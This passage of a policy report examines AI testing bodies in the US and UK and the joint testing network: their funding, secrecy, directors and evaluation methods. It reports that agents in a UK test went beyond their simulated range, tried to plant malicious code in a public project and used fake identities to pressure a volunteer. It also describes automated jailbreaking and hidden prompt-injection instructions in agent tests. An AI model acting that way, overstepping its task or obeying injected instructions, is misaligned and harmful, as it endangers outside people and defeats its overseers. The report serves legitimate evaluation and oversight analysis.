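Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026, and the same amount in each of the two previous years. The 2026 money was part of $55 million for all of NIST's AI work, according to a letter to Congress from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups. NIST's own documents give slightly higher figures of $11 million for CAISI and $56 million for all its AI work. CAISI also has a loan of $10 million over two years from a federal technology fund, which brought its total funding for 2026 to about $15 million.

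The administration asked for much more in 2027, at the expense of other research. These are the amounts, in millions of dollars, from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* and the slides of Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*:

| | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 11 | 27 |
| All AI work, including CAISI | 56 | 73 |
| Quantum science and technology | 90 | 62 |
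| Fundamental and applied metrology | 253 | 204 |
| All laboratory programmes | 844 | 729 |

The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) puts the cut to NIST as a whole at 53.8%. Much of this is money for local projects that members of Congress had added to the 2026 budget. Without those projects, the cut is about 28% overall and about 14% for the laboratories. The remaining cut is still large, and it falls partly on the general measurement research from which NIST borrows methods for AI.

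Of the $16 million in new money for CAISI, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and published evaluations. The plan includes 34 new posts, including AI scientists and two specialists in offensive hacking. In the first year, salaries account for less than a quarter of the increase, and most of the rest goes on things such as research contracts, equipment and computing services. The highest salary in the plan is $169,279. At a House hearing in July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that people with the skills to test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. He hoped to attract them for limited "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

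NIST also set a target that outsiders can check. With the increase, CAISI would publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027, rising to twelve a year by 2029, compared with four or five without it.

By mid-June 2026 a House committee had approved slightly less for NIST's laboratories than the administration wanted, and the Senate had not yet produced its version. The new fiscal year began on 1 October, but on 8 November the Associated Press still reported CAISI's allocation as $10 million a year, so CAISI had apparently not received the increase.

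### The bill in Congress

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has sponsored a separate bill, H.R. 9363, that would write CAISI into law. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money in its annual budget. It would also change the centre's name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and call for a study of whether to move it out of NIST.

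Obernolte considers $20 million insufficient. He proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could yet know the right amount. According to Transformer, another reason for the lower figure was a House rule that bars a bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Committee on Appropriations, which was $20 million at the time. The British institute's budget is about $80 million if the Associated Press's ratio of eight to one is right. That makes $100 million seem less excessive, but it does not show how much testing the United States needs.

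On the same day, the committee approved several related bills. One would make permanent the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and students access to computing power and data. Others would have NIST track flaws in AI systems, develop ways to document models, and support standards for tracing where digital content comes from.

Obernolte had a new argument in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. He told Kratsios at the hearing that the attack "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission". The attack shows that the danger is real, but its link to CAISI's budget is less direct. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents had broken in during a cybersecurity evaluation. A government centre that tests models shortly before their release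 would probably not have prevented such an accident, however large its budget. With more staff, it could check how developers isolate their test systems, but only if they gave it access.

After the committee's vote, the bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate. A month later, Obernolte and Kratsios were still discussing how much money CAISI should get. In November, CAISI had neither the $20 million nor a permanent director.

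### Lost directors and missing reports

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI and lost the post four days later. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising he had worked at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports an official's statement that Fall's appointment was interim from the start. Since then the director of NIST, Arvind Raman, has also been acting director of CAISI.

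At about the same time, the administration began to restrict public information about CAISI's work. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website on CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The Republican senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House that month asking it to allow publication "to the extent possible". In August Khanna asked for an explanation of the blocked reports, the removed documents and the loss of both directors. He also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had asked for them in its own Action Plan.

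In July, however, NIST's website carried the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The two institutes reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop tools for cyberattacks. No comparable report on an American model appeared. The administration may be willing to publish findings about Chinese models, or it may have made an exception for a joint project with an ally.

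The latest concern is who gives the centre its instructions. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so their claim is less certain than the changes of director, which the Commerce Department confirmed.

CAISI had little influence even before this. Transformer reports that CAISI played only a peripheral role when the government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, in 2026. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models a few days earlier, but presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders shaped the decision.

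### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gives other agencies the leading role in testing AI models for hacking ability. He told the Treasury Secretary and the heads of two security agencies to create a "classified benchmarking process" within 60 days, according to The American Bazaar. The two agencies are the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks.

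Participation is voluntary. A developer can ask the government to assess a new model, which the agencies then put through secret tests. If the model exceeds a secret threshold, the director of the NSA can designate it a "covered frontier model". The government asks the developer for access to such a model for up to 30 days before its first release, which goes to "trusted partners" such as operators of critical infrastructure, who can then find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those it should help.

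*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the scheme "voluntary in form" but notes that it creates a lot of institutional machinery. The director of the NSA decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers, so a company might submit a model without learning the results.

### Arguments for and against secrecy

The case for secrecy is strongest for tests of hacking ability. A detailed report on which attacks a model can carry out would help defenders, but it would also help criminals choose which model to use and for what. Good tests may rely on software flaws that are not yet public, or on what the NSA knows about foreign attackers. Secret test questions are also less likely to leak into training data. Budd, who wants CAISI to publish more, agrees that the NSA's expertise is critical for finding weaknesses that affect national security.

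A separate argument for CAISI's closeness to the White House is that officials may pay more attention to a centre that reports to the president's staff. CAISI's findings had little influence on the government's decision about Mythos. Supporters of the change told the Associated Press that it could bring more prominence and perhaps more funding. However, Kratsios had already backed more resources for CAISI in July, when it was simply a part of NIST. The next budgets will show whether the new arrangement brings in more money.

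Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, though they have no proven case at CAISI. But secrecy would make one hard to detect, and the removal of a director because of his former employer suggests that politics already affects the centre.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, and a classified benchmark has even fewer potential reviewers than a private one such as FrontierMath. An error could delay a harmless model or clear a dangerous one.

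The reasons for keeping hacking tests secret do not apply to everything CAISI does. An attacker learns little from a model's score in mathematics or from a finding that it repeats government propaganda. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press (AP) that treating model safety as a matter of national security pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The AP report also contrasts CAISI with the federal agency that crash-tests cars and publishes its data. Published results help buyers compare cars and give manufacturers a reason to improve bad ones, but buyers cannot use the results of classified tests.

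The government could withhold the hacking tasks and the details of successful attacks, but publish its methods, general results and margins of error. The joint report on Kimi K3 suggests that this is possible even for hacking tests. Publishing this information would also help CAISI meet its own target of eight published reports a year.

### A proposal for outside assessors

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu accepts that the benchmarks will be classified but objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts in a position to catch errors. She proposes that the Defense Department appoint assessors from among the federally funded research and development centres, which work for the government under long-term agreements. Her examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory,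 Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and a national security centre run by the non-profit MITRE.

Liu would choose the centres because they have worked on AI and cybersecurity and already have secure buildings and technical staff. She adds that their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, a programme in which assessors check the security of cloud services before the government uses them. Liu concedes that another step would take time and money, but she considers this manageable because the centres already hold Defense Department contracts.

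The proposal deals well with the conflict of interest over company funding, since a centre that takes no money from OpenAI or Google has little to fear from offending them. It does less about the centre's dependence on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint the assessors and pays for much of their work. A centre that repeatedly contradicted the NSA might worry about its next contract. The "existing working relationships" that Liu counts as an advantage could also make it harder to disagree.

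The comparison with FedRAMP is also imperfect. Its assessors check a cloud service against a published list of security requirements, so two of them should reach similar conclusions. Researchers have no equally settled way to measure a model's hacking ability. An assessor would have to judge both whether the NSA's benchmark measures the right thing and whether the agency had applied it correctly. That takes specialists whom CAISI already struggles to recruit, and the research centres would compete for the same people. The work would also have to fit into the 30 days of access or delay the release.

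The government could test the idea with a small trial before building a full system. A research centre could repeat some of the NSA's assessments without knowing the agency's conclusions, and the government could then publish how often the two agreed without revealing any secret tasks. Frequent disagreement would suggest a problem with the benchmark. Close agreement would give outsiders some reason to trust it, though both bodies could still have missed the same problems.

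Liu's second recommendation would be easier to carry out. She wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a "trusted partner", after consulting the NSA and CISA. There are no public criteria now, so a rural hospital that wants early access to a powerful model cannot tell whether it qualifies or why a larger competitor was accepted. NIST could publish the criteria without disclosing anything about how the NSA tests models.

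## The UK AI Security Institute: testing models inside government

AISI does much the same job as CAISI, with a budget several times as large. It tests powerful AI models before and after release and does its own research on making them safer. But it has no more legal power than CAISI. In September 2026, the US government asked American developers to withhold their newest models from AISI.

### Structure and access

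AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting between the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* in The Indian Express. They told him that AI's abilities were accelerating, with serious consequences for jobs and national security. Sunak announced the institute that November and later said in an interview that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

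AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which also funds it. The Royal Society, by contrast, controlled the early National Physical Laboratory. In May 2026 AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. Her two roles gave AISI's findings a direct route to the head of government, which CAISI's findings on Mythos seem to have lacked. AISI's position inside government also means that its independence depends on ministers.

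AISI tests models under voluntary arrangements with developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* points out that AISI, unlike a regulator, does not approve or ban models. Developers get a free examination by specialists, who report the flaws they find. AISI gets early access to the models and can often test them without some of the filters that protect the public versions.

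How much else AISI learns from developers is unclear. The institute says that companies give it "privileged access to their development approaches", while The Indian Express reports that its researchers are not told how the top models are trained. Both could be true if, for example, a company explains its safety methods but not its training data. Without knowing the training data, testers cannot rule out that a model has already seen the test questions.

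### Money and staff

DSIT (2025) gave AISI £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the following four years. Those four years make up the £240 million the government announced in 2025. A column in Mint puts the £240 million next to an annual budget of about £66 million, which could give the impression that AISI receives both.

£60 million is about $80 million at the exchange rate The Indian Express used. It is 9% less than AISI received in 2025/26, and if prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy only what £56.5 million did in 2026/27. DSIT described the money as enough to "maintain current operations". Over the same four years, the department planned to spend £558 million on the National Measurement System, which supports measurement in every other field.

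The plan changed in October 2026, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, as part of a larger AI package. The Treasury gave no period for the sum, although it did for some other items. If spread over the three financial years from April 2027, the money would raise AISI's budget from £60 million to £100 million a year. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirms that the money was in the Budget.

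techUK, the technology industry's trade association, had lobbied for the increase. Its *Budget Bytes* (2026) calls the increase "a welcome win" and praises AISI's technical expertise. The praise may be deserved, but companies also have reason to prefer a well-funded institute to a regulator, because only a regulator could stop them.

AISI has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Technical staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. This is more than CAISI plans to pay its new staff but far less than AI companies pay, and some AISI staff turned down offers worth millions of dollars.

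Many of the people who can test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Leung came from OpenAI, and the chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic's value may have risen from about $4 billion to $900 billion since early 2023, so the stake would have been worth a great deal. Unlike the removal of Collin Burns from CAISI, selling shares lets the institute keep the expert, but it cannot remove friendships or the hope of a future job.

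### From access to results

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the institute tests hacking ability. The developer gives AISI access to a model and allows it to switch off the cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with an attack. AISI does this to find out the most that the model can do. A criminal may find a way around the filters, so a test with them on could make the model look safer than it is.

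AISI then sets up a cyber range, a simulated network that resembles a real organisation's. It gives an AI agent a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and the agent works towards it over many steps without human help. The agent runs inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer, which separates the agent from AISI's other systems.

A task like this is easy to score, because the agent either finds the data or doesn't. This avoids some of the problems with the coding benchmarks, where faulty tests rejected correct repairs. In a long attack, evaluators can also count how many steps the agent completes, to distinguish a model that fails at the start from one that almost succeeds.

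The same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so AISI repeats each test. In July 2026 it ran seven models a total of 122 times on two ranges. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 35, which left an average of about nine for each of the other five. If a model succeeds half the time, the 95% confidence interval is about ±15 percentage points after 43 runs and ±33 after nine. Tests of this size can reveal large differences between models but will often miss small ones.

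AISI publishes many of its tools, including Inspect, open-source evaluation software that presents tasks to a model, records what it does and scores the results. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so Inspect has the features of a public good. Swann found only a weak case for public spending on measuring tools, but he assumed that a tool costs money to make for each new user. A university can use Inspect without writing its own software, and anyone can check the code for mistakes. Repeating one of AISI's tests is harder, because an outsider would also need the tasks and a version of the model with its filters off.

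To test safeguards, a team at AISI tries to get dangerous answers from a model with its protections switched on. A reporter for The Indian Express watched four experts ask a chatbot how to make a biological weapon. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of varied prompts, and it eventually gave them instructions.

According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, AISI tested 22 models with 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards or make them perform illicit tasks. All 22 were vulnerable, and the attempts led to more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about 3.4 for every 100 attempts. An attacker can keep trying, and if every attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of success, 100 attempts would give about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

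AISI did not name the 22 models. In January 2026 Raconteur counted only two detailed public evaluations of particular models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AISI shares much of its other work only with certain companies and government agencies. Keeping the successful prompts secret makes sense for the same reasons as keeping CAISI's hacking tasks secret. Without the models' names, however, a hospital choosing a chatbot learns that all the models have weaknesses but can't tell which has the fewest, and the developer of the worst one loses no customers over the results.

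### Studies of hacking and persuasion

In spring 2026 AISI tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. The Indian Express reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much more quickly. AISI was also the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had decided not to release to the public because of its hacking ability. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely.

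A long chain of steps is a demanding test because the errors add up. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of completing each step, that the steps are independent, and that it cannot go back after a failure:

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A small gain in reliability can therefore turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, though the effect is smaller in practice because real agents can often retry a step. The result shows that these models can plan and carry out a long attack, which short, separate exercises cannot show. They might still fail against a real company, whose staff may notice the intruder and shut the system down.

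Another AISI study, from July 2026, compared open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. It found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

This is one of AISI's most useful results for people who defend computer systems. A developer can add filters to a closed model or withdraw it, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. The gap is therefore a rough estimate of how long defenders have between when a hacking skill first appears in a closed model and when it appears in a model that anyone can run without filters. The estimate is rough because it comes from two models and the next open-weight model may arrive sooner or later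 than the trend suggests. It also measures only the time between public releases, and a developer may have had the closed model for months before releasing it.

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models overall, with hacking among its weakest fields. This suggests a gap of more than eight months on hacking alone, but AISI found a shorter one. Both results could be right, because the institutes used different tasks and may have compared the model with different rivals. However, a minister who reads both reports cannot tell whether defenders have four months or nine. According to Raconteur, OpenAI and Anthropic have complained that the two institutes lack a common method.

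AISI also found, in large-scale experiments published in *Science*, that chatbots can shift people's political opinions.

Experiments on persuasion have to be large because people's opinions vary far more than a single conversation is likely to change them. Suppose that researchers ask people to rate a policy from 0 to 100, that the ratings have a standard deviation *σ* of 25 points, and that a chatbot moves the average by *δ* = 2 points. A common rule for the number of people needed in each group is

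*n* ≈ 16*σ*²/*δ*² = 16 × 625 / 4 = 2,500

With groups of this size, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting the effect. They would need 5,000 people to compare one chatbot with no chatbot, and many more to find out which features make a chatbot persuasive.

An experiment like this can establish that a conversation caused a change of opinion, which is difficult to do with data from a real election. It is weaker evidence about what would happen in an election. Voters have to choose to talk to the chatbot, they also hear arguments from the other side, and someone who rates a policy slightly higher may still vote the same way. Unlike most of AISI's tests of particular models, this study was published in a scientific journal, so independent reviewers could examine its methods.

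### The incident of July 2026

AISI's tests can cause harm. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems during a test of seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. They found that some of the agents had gone beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour.

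AISI eventually identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions had caused real harm, but it admitted that they sometimes came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being alert.

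Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. That is about 21% of runs for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts on a public website that later agents found and used. Most of the actions were also part of one long effort by a single agent. The percentages therefore cannot be used to estimate how often either model would behave like this elsewhere.

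AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download the tools a human attacker would use. It had not told them to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the task also led the agent to believe that it could not reach its goal within the rules. But agents sometimes broke out of the task even when their instructions were correct. AISI does not know how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

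The institute's description of the discovery as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover" is only partly convincing. The activity began on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed, and AISI found it through general security monitoring because it had no system for watching the test itself. The people the agents contacted had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that detecting an incident afterwards "will not be enough".

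AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests and promised to restrict internet access more tightly, monitor tests while they were running, and design them on the assumption that an agent may try to exceed its task. On 1 October, AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes with help from the NCSC and could resume most of its tests. It also planned to have METR, the non-profit evaluator, review the incident. An outside review is valuable because the only full account so far comes from AISI, which made the mistakes.

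The new controls may make the tests less realistic. An agent that cannot download an attacker's usual tools may do worse in a test than it would for a criminal, and AISI would then underestimate the danger. Evaluators could copy the necessary tools into the closed network before the test, but that takes more work, and they have to guess which tools a model will need.

OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face earlier the same month, so the problem is not limited to governments. But a public institute has less excuse, because it runs such tests to protect the public. It also has no product to sell, which gives it less reason to hide what went wrong. AISI described the incident in detail within about a month, named both models, and admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider a risk it had accepted with earlier, weaker models.

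### Dependence on developers and on Washington

The most obvious criticism of AISI is that it can test only what developers choose to give it. This caused little visible trouble for almost three years, but on 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

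Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

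AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, replied in a letter to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic had not singled out AISI. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes his argument that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". By this argument, AISI can follow the progress of AI without seeing every model. That is reasonable for tracking trends, but AISI could still miss a model with a dangerous flaw.

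The British government regained its access within weeks. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would again be able to test the leading models before release. AISI had already resumed testing, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* also quotes him as "very confident" that AISI will be able to test the latest generation of models.

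A common proposal is to give a testing institute the legal power to make companies hand over their models. This might have helped if Anthropic had refused for its own reasons, but it would not have settled a dispute with Washington. If Britain banned the sale of untested models, a company could leave Britain out of its launch. A legal power might also make developers less cooperative. They now let AISI switch off their filters because they trust it, but a company forced to hand over a model may give no more than the law requires.

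### From safety to security

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to Parliament that the new name "better reflects" the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

The change brought a new team on criminal misuse and new partnerships with the interior ministry, the defence ministry's laboratory and the NCSC, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. These partners know how attackers behave, which AI researchers may not know.

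Critics worry about the harms that this focus leaves out. A recruitment program that rejects qualified women, for instance, can do a lot of damage without involving a criminal or foreign enemy, and it fits none of Kyle's examples. Bias and discrimination are also missing from the examples of research areas on AISI's website. Other public bodies can deal with some of these harms, but they rarely have AISI's computing power or access to models.

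Safety research in the narrower sense seems to have lost little. AISI's list still includes alignment, ways to control AI systems that do not behave as intended, and AI's influence on people's views. The institute also funds outside alignment research through grants. The July incident shows why safety and security would be difficult to separate strictly. The agents' behaviour was an alignment failure, because nobody had asked them to deceive anyone, but the result looked like a cyberattack.

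The announcement of the new name also raised a question about independence. In the same DSIT press release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he looked forward to exploring how its chatbot Claude could help British government agencies. The ministry that tests Anthropic's models was therefore also discussing their use in public services. In October 2026 the government accepted up to £200 million in credits for AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new biosecurity laboratory. There is no evidence that either arrangement has affected AISI's findings, but a government that hopes for a company's help may be reluctant to embarrass it.

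### Influence on releases

There is clearer evidence that AISI finds flaws than that its findings change what companies do. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks safeguards, told The Indian Express that his group broke through the protections of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. AISI passes such results to the developers, who Davies said "try to fix it, report something back to us."

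This is good evidence that AISI helps developers repair their models. It is weaker evidence that AISI influences whether they release them, since Davies gives no example of a company delaying or cancelling a launch because of AISI. Mythos is not an example either, because Anthropic had already decided to withhold it from the public when AISI published its results. Companies may also have found some of the flaws without AISI's help.

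AISI does not claim the power to stop a release. It writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. It wants to work out good practice with them, and that practice could later become part of formal technical standards. Such standards could give AISI's findings more weight with buyers, although developers will help write them and can object to the ones that cost developers most.

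AISI could make its influence easier to judge without helping attackers. Once a year, it could publish how many serious flaws it reported to each developer, how many the developer fixed before release, and how many remained when AISI retested the model. Developers might object to being compared, and under a voluntary system they could respond by submitting fewer models.

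## Joint testing by several governments and the International AI Safety Report

CAISI and AISI gave different estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the leading models, and part of the difference may come from how they tested it. Since 2024 a network of national institutes has run joint tests to learn how much a result depends on who runs the test. Governments have also backed a yearly report in which independent scientists summarise the evidence on AI risks.

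### The network and its new name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, although Chinese developers make some of the most capable open-weight models. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the members as technical organisations that would help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them.

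In December 2025 the governments renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflects the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and better measurement should build the trust people need before they adopt AI. AISI and CAISI had both dropped the word "safety" from their names earlier that year, so the change seems part of a wider political shift from preventing harm towards encouraging use. The joint tests had been about methods from the beginning, so the new name did not change their direction.

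### Three teams and one model

In October and November 2024, teams from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores on two public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. SQuAD 2.0 consists of questions about short texts. Some of the questions can't be answered from the text, and a model loses points if it invents an answer.

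| | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first result | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| GSM8K, after the teams corrected their code | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1 score) | 77.5% | 73.3% | 82.7% |

The F1 score gives partial credit. It combines precision *P*, the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer, with recall *R*, the share of the correct answer that the model gave:

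F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If the correct answer is "in March 1901" and the model writes "March 1901", *P* is 1, *R* is 2/3 and the score is 0.8.

On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and told it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples, but their first scores were 6.5 points apart. The teams shared their code, read the model's answers together, and found two causes. One was how each team's software picked the final answer out of the text. For instance, a program that expects a bare number might reject "18 dollars". The other was the limit on output length, since a model that runs out of space before it finishes reasoning gets no credit. After the teams fixed these problems, the model's error rate in Singapore's test fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, which means the test had caused about six in ten of the mistakes first counted against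 the model.

The gap on SQuAD 2.0 had a different cause. The American team wrote detailed instructions for this benchmark and asked the model to reason step by step, while the other two teams gave basic instructions. No team had made a mistake, but the American score is closer to the best the model can do, and the British score is closer to what a casual user would get.

The British and American teams each reported a chance error of less than half a point on SQuAD 2.0, but their scores were 9.4 points apart. A margin of error of the kind NIST recommends would not have shown this difference, because it is calculated as if the method stays the same. Gaps of this size matter when people compare models. In CAISI's SWE-bench Verified results, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 were only five points apart.

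The pilot covered one model, and the network knew that leading models already scored near the top of these benchmarks. Harder tasks with longer answers allow more such differences.

### The same questions in ten languages

The second exercise tested whether a model's safeguards hold outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members translated about 700 English prompts, in whole or in part, into nine other languages, including Farsi, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Singapore tested two open-weight models with them, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. An AI judge graded the answers, and people who knew each language then graded them again.

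On average, the human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but every language was within about 10 to 15 points of English. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 points on some kinds of harm. The published results do not show which model was which, so a Kenyan ministry could not use them to choose between the two.

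The AI judge disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. These rates are about as large as the differences between languages that the exercise was meant to measure, so if a study had relied on the judge alone, grading errors could have looked like weak safeguards. Most often, the judge accepted an answer because it began with a warning, even though the model then gave harmful help. In a similar case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's lock of hair, and the model explained what the test would need before mentioning legal and ethical concerns. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human grader did not.

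The judge could also be inconsistent. It treated a ballad about a gunslinger with illegal ammunition as an endorsement of illegal weapons when the gunslinger had an Afghan name, but not when he was called Caleb. Human graders are an imperfect standard too, because most languages had few of them and some graders changed their minds when they saw the same answer again.

Translation can change what a question tests. One prompt asked for help that would infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian team that graded the Cantonese answers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a helpful answer was harmless there. The models also did not always reply in the language of the prompt. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and 42% in Mandarin, so its "Cantonese" score is poor evidence of how it would answer in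 Cantonese.

### Tests of agents

In July 2025 the network published a third exercise, on agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. The first, which Singapore led, covered fraud and leaks of private information in nine languages. Each agent received 156 tasks per language and a set of simulated tools, such as programs for reading files or sending money. Some tasks were openly criminal. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file containing a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's data to a stranger. The agent passed if it ignored that instruction, but failed if it obeyed it or refused the harmless request.

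One agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average, and the other about 23%. The two AI judges disagreed with the human graders more often than the judge in the second exercise had. Depending on the language, one disagreed on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. An agent's record is harder to grade than a single answer because the judge has to follow a series of actions. It has to decide, for instance, whether an agent has failed if it starts a fraud and then stops to ask a question.

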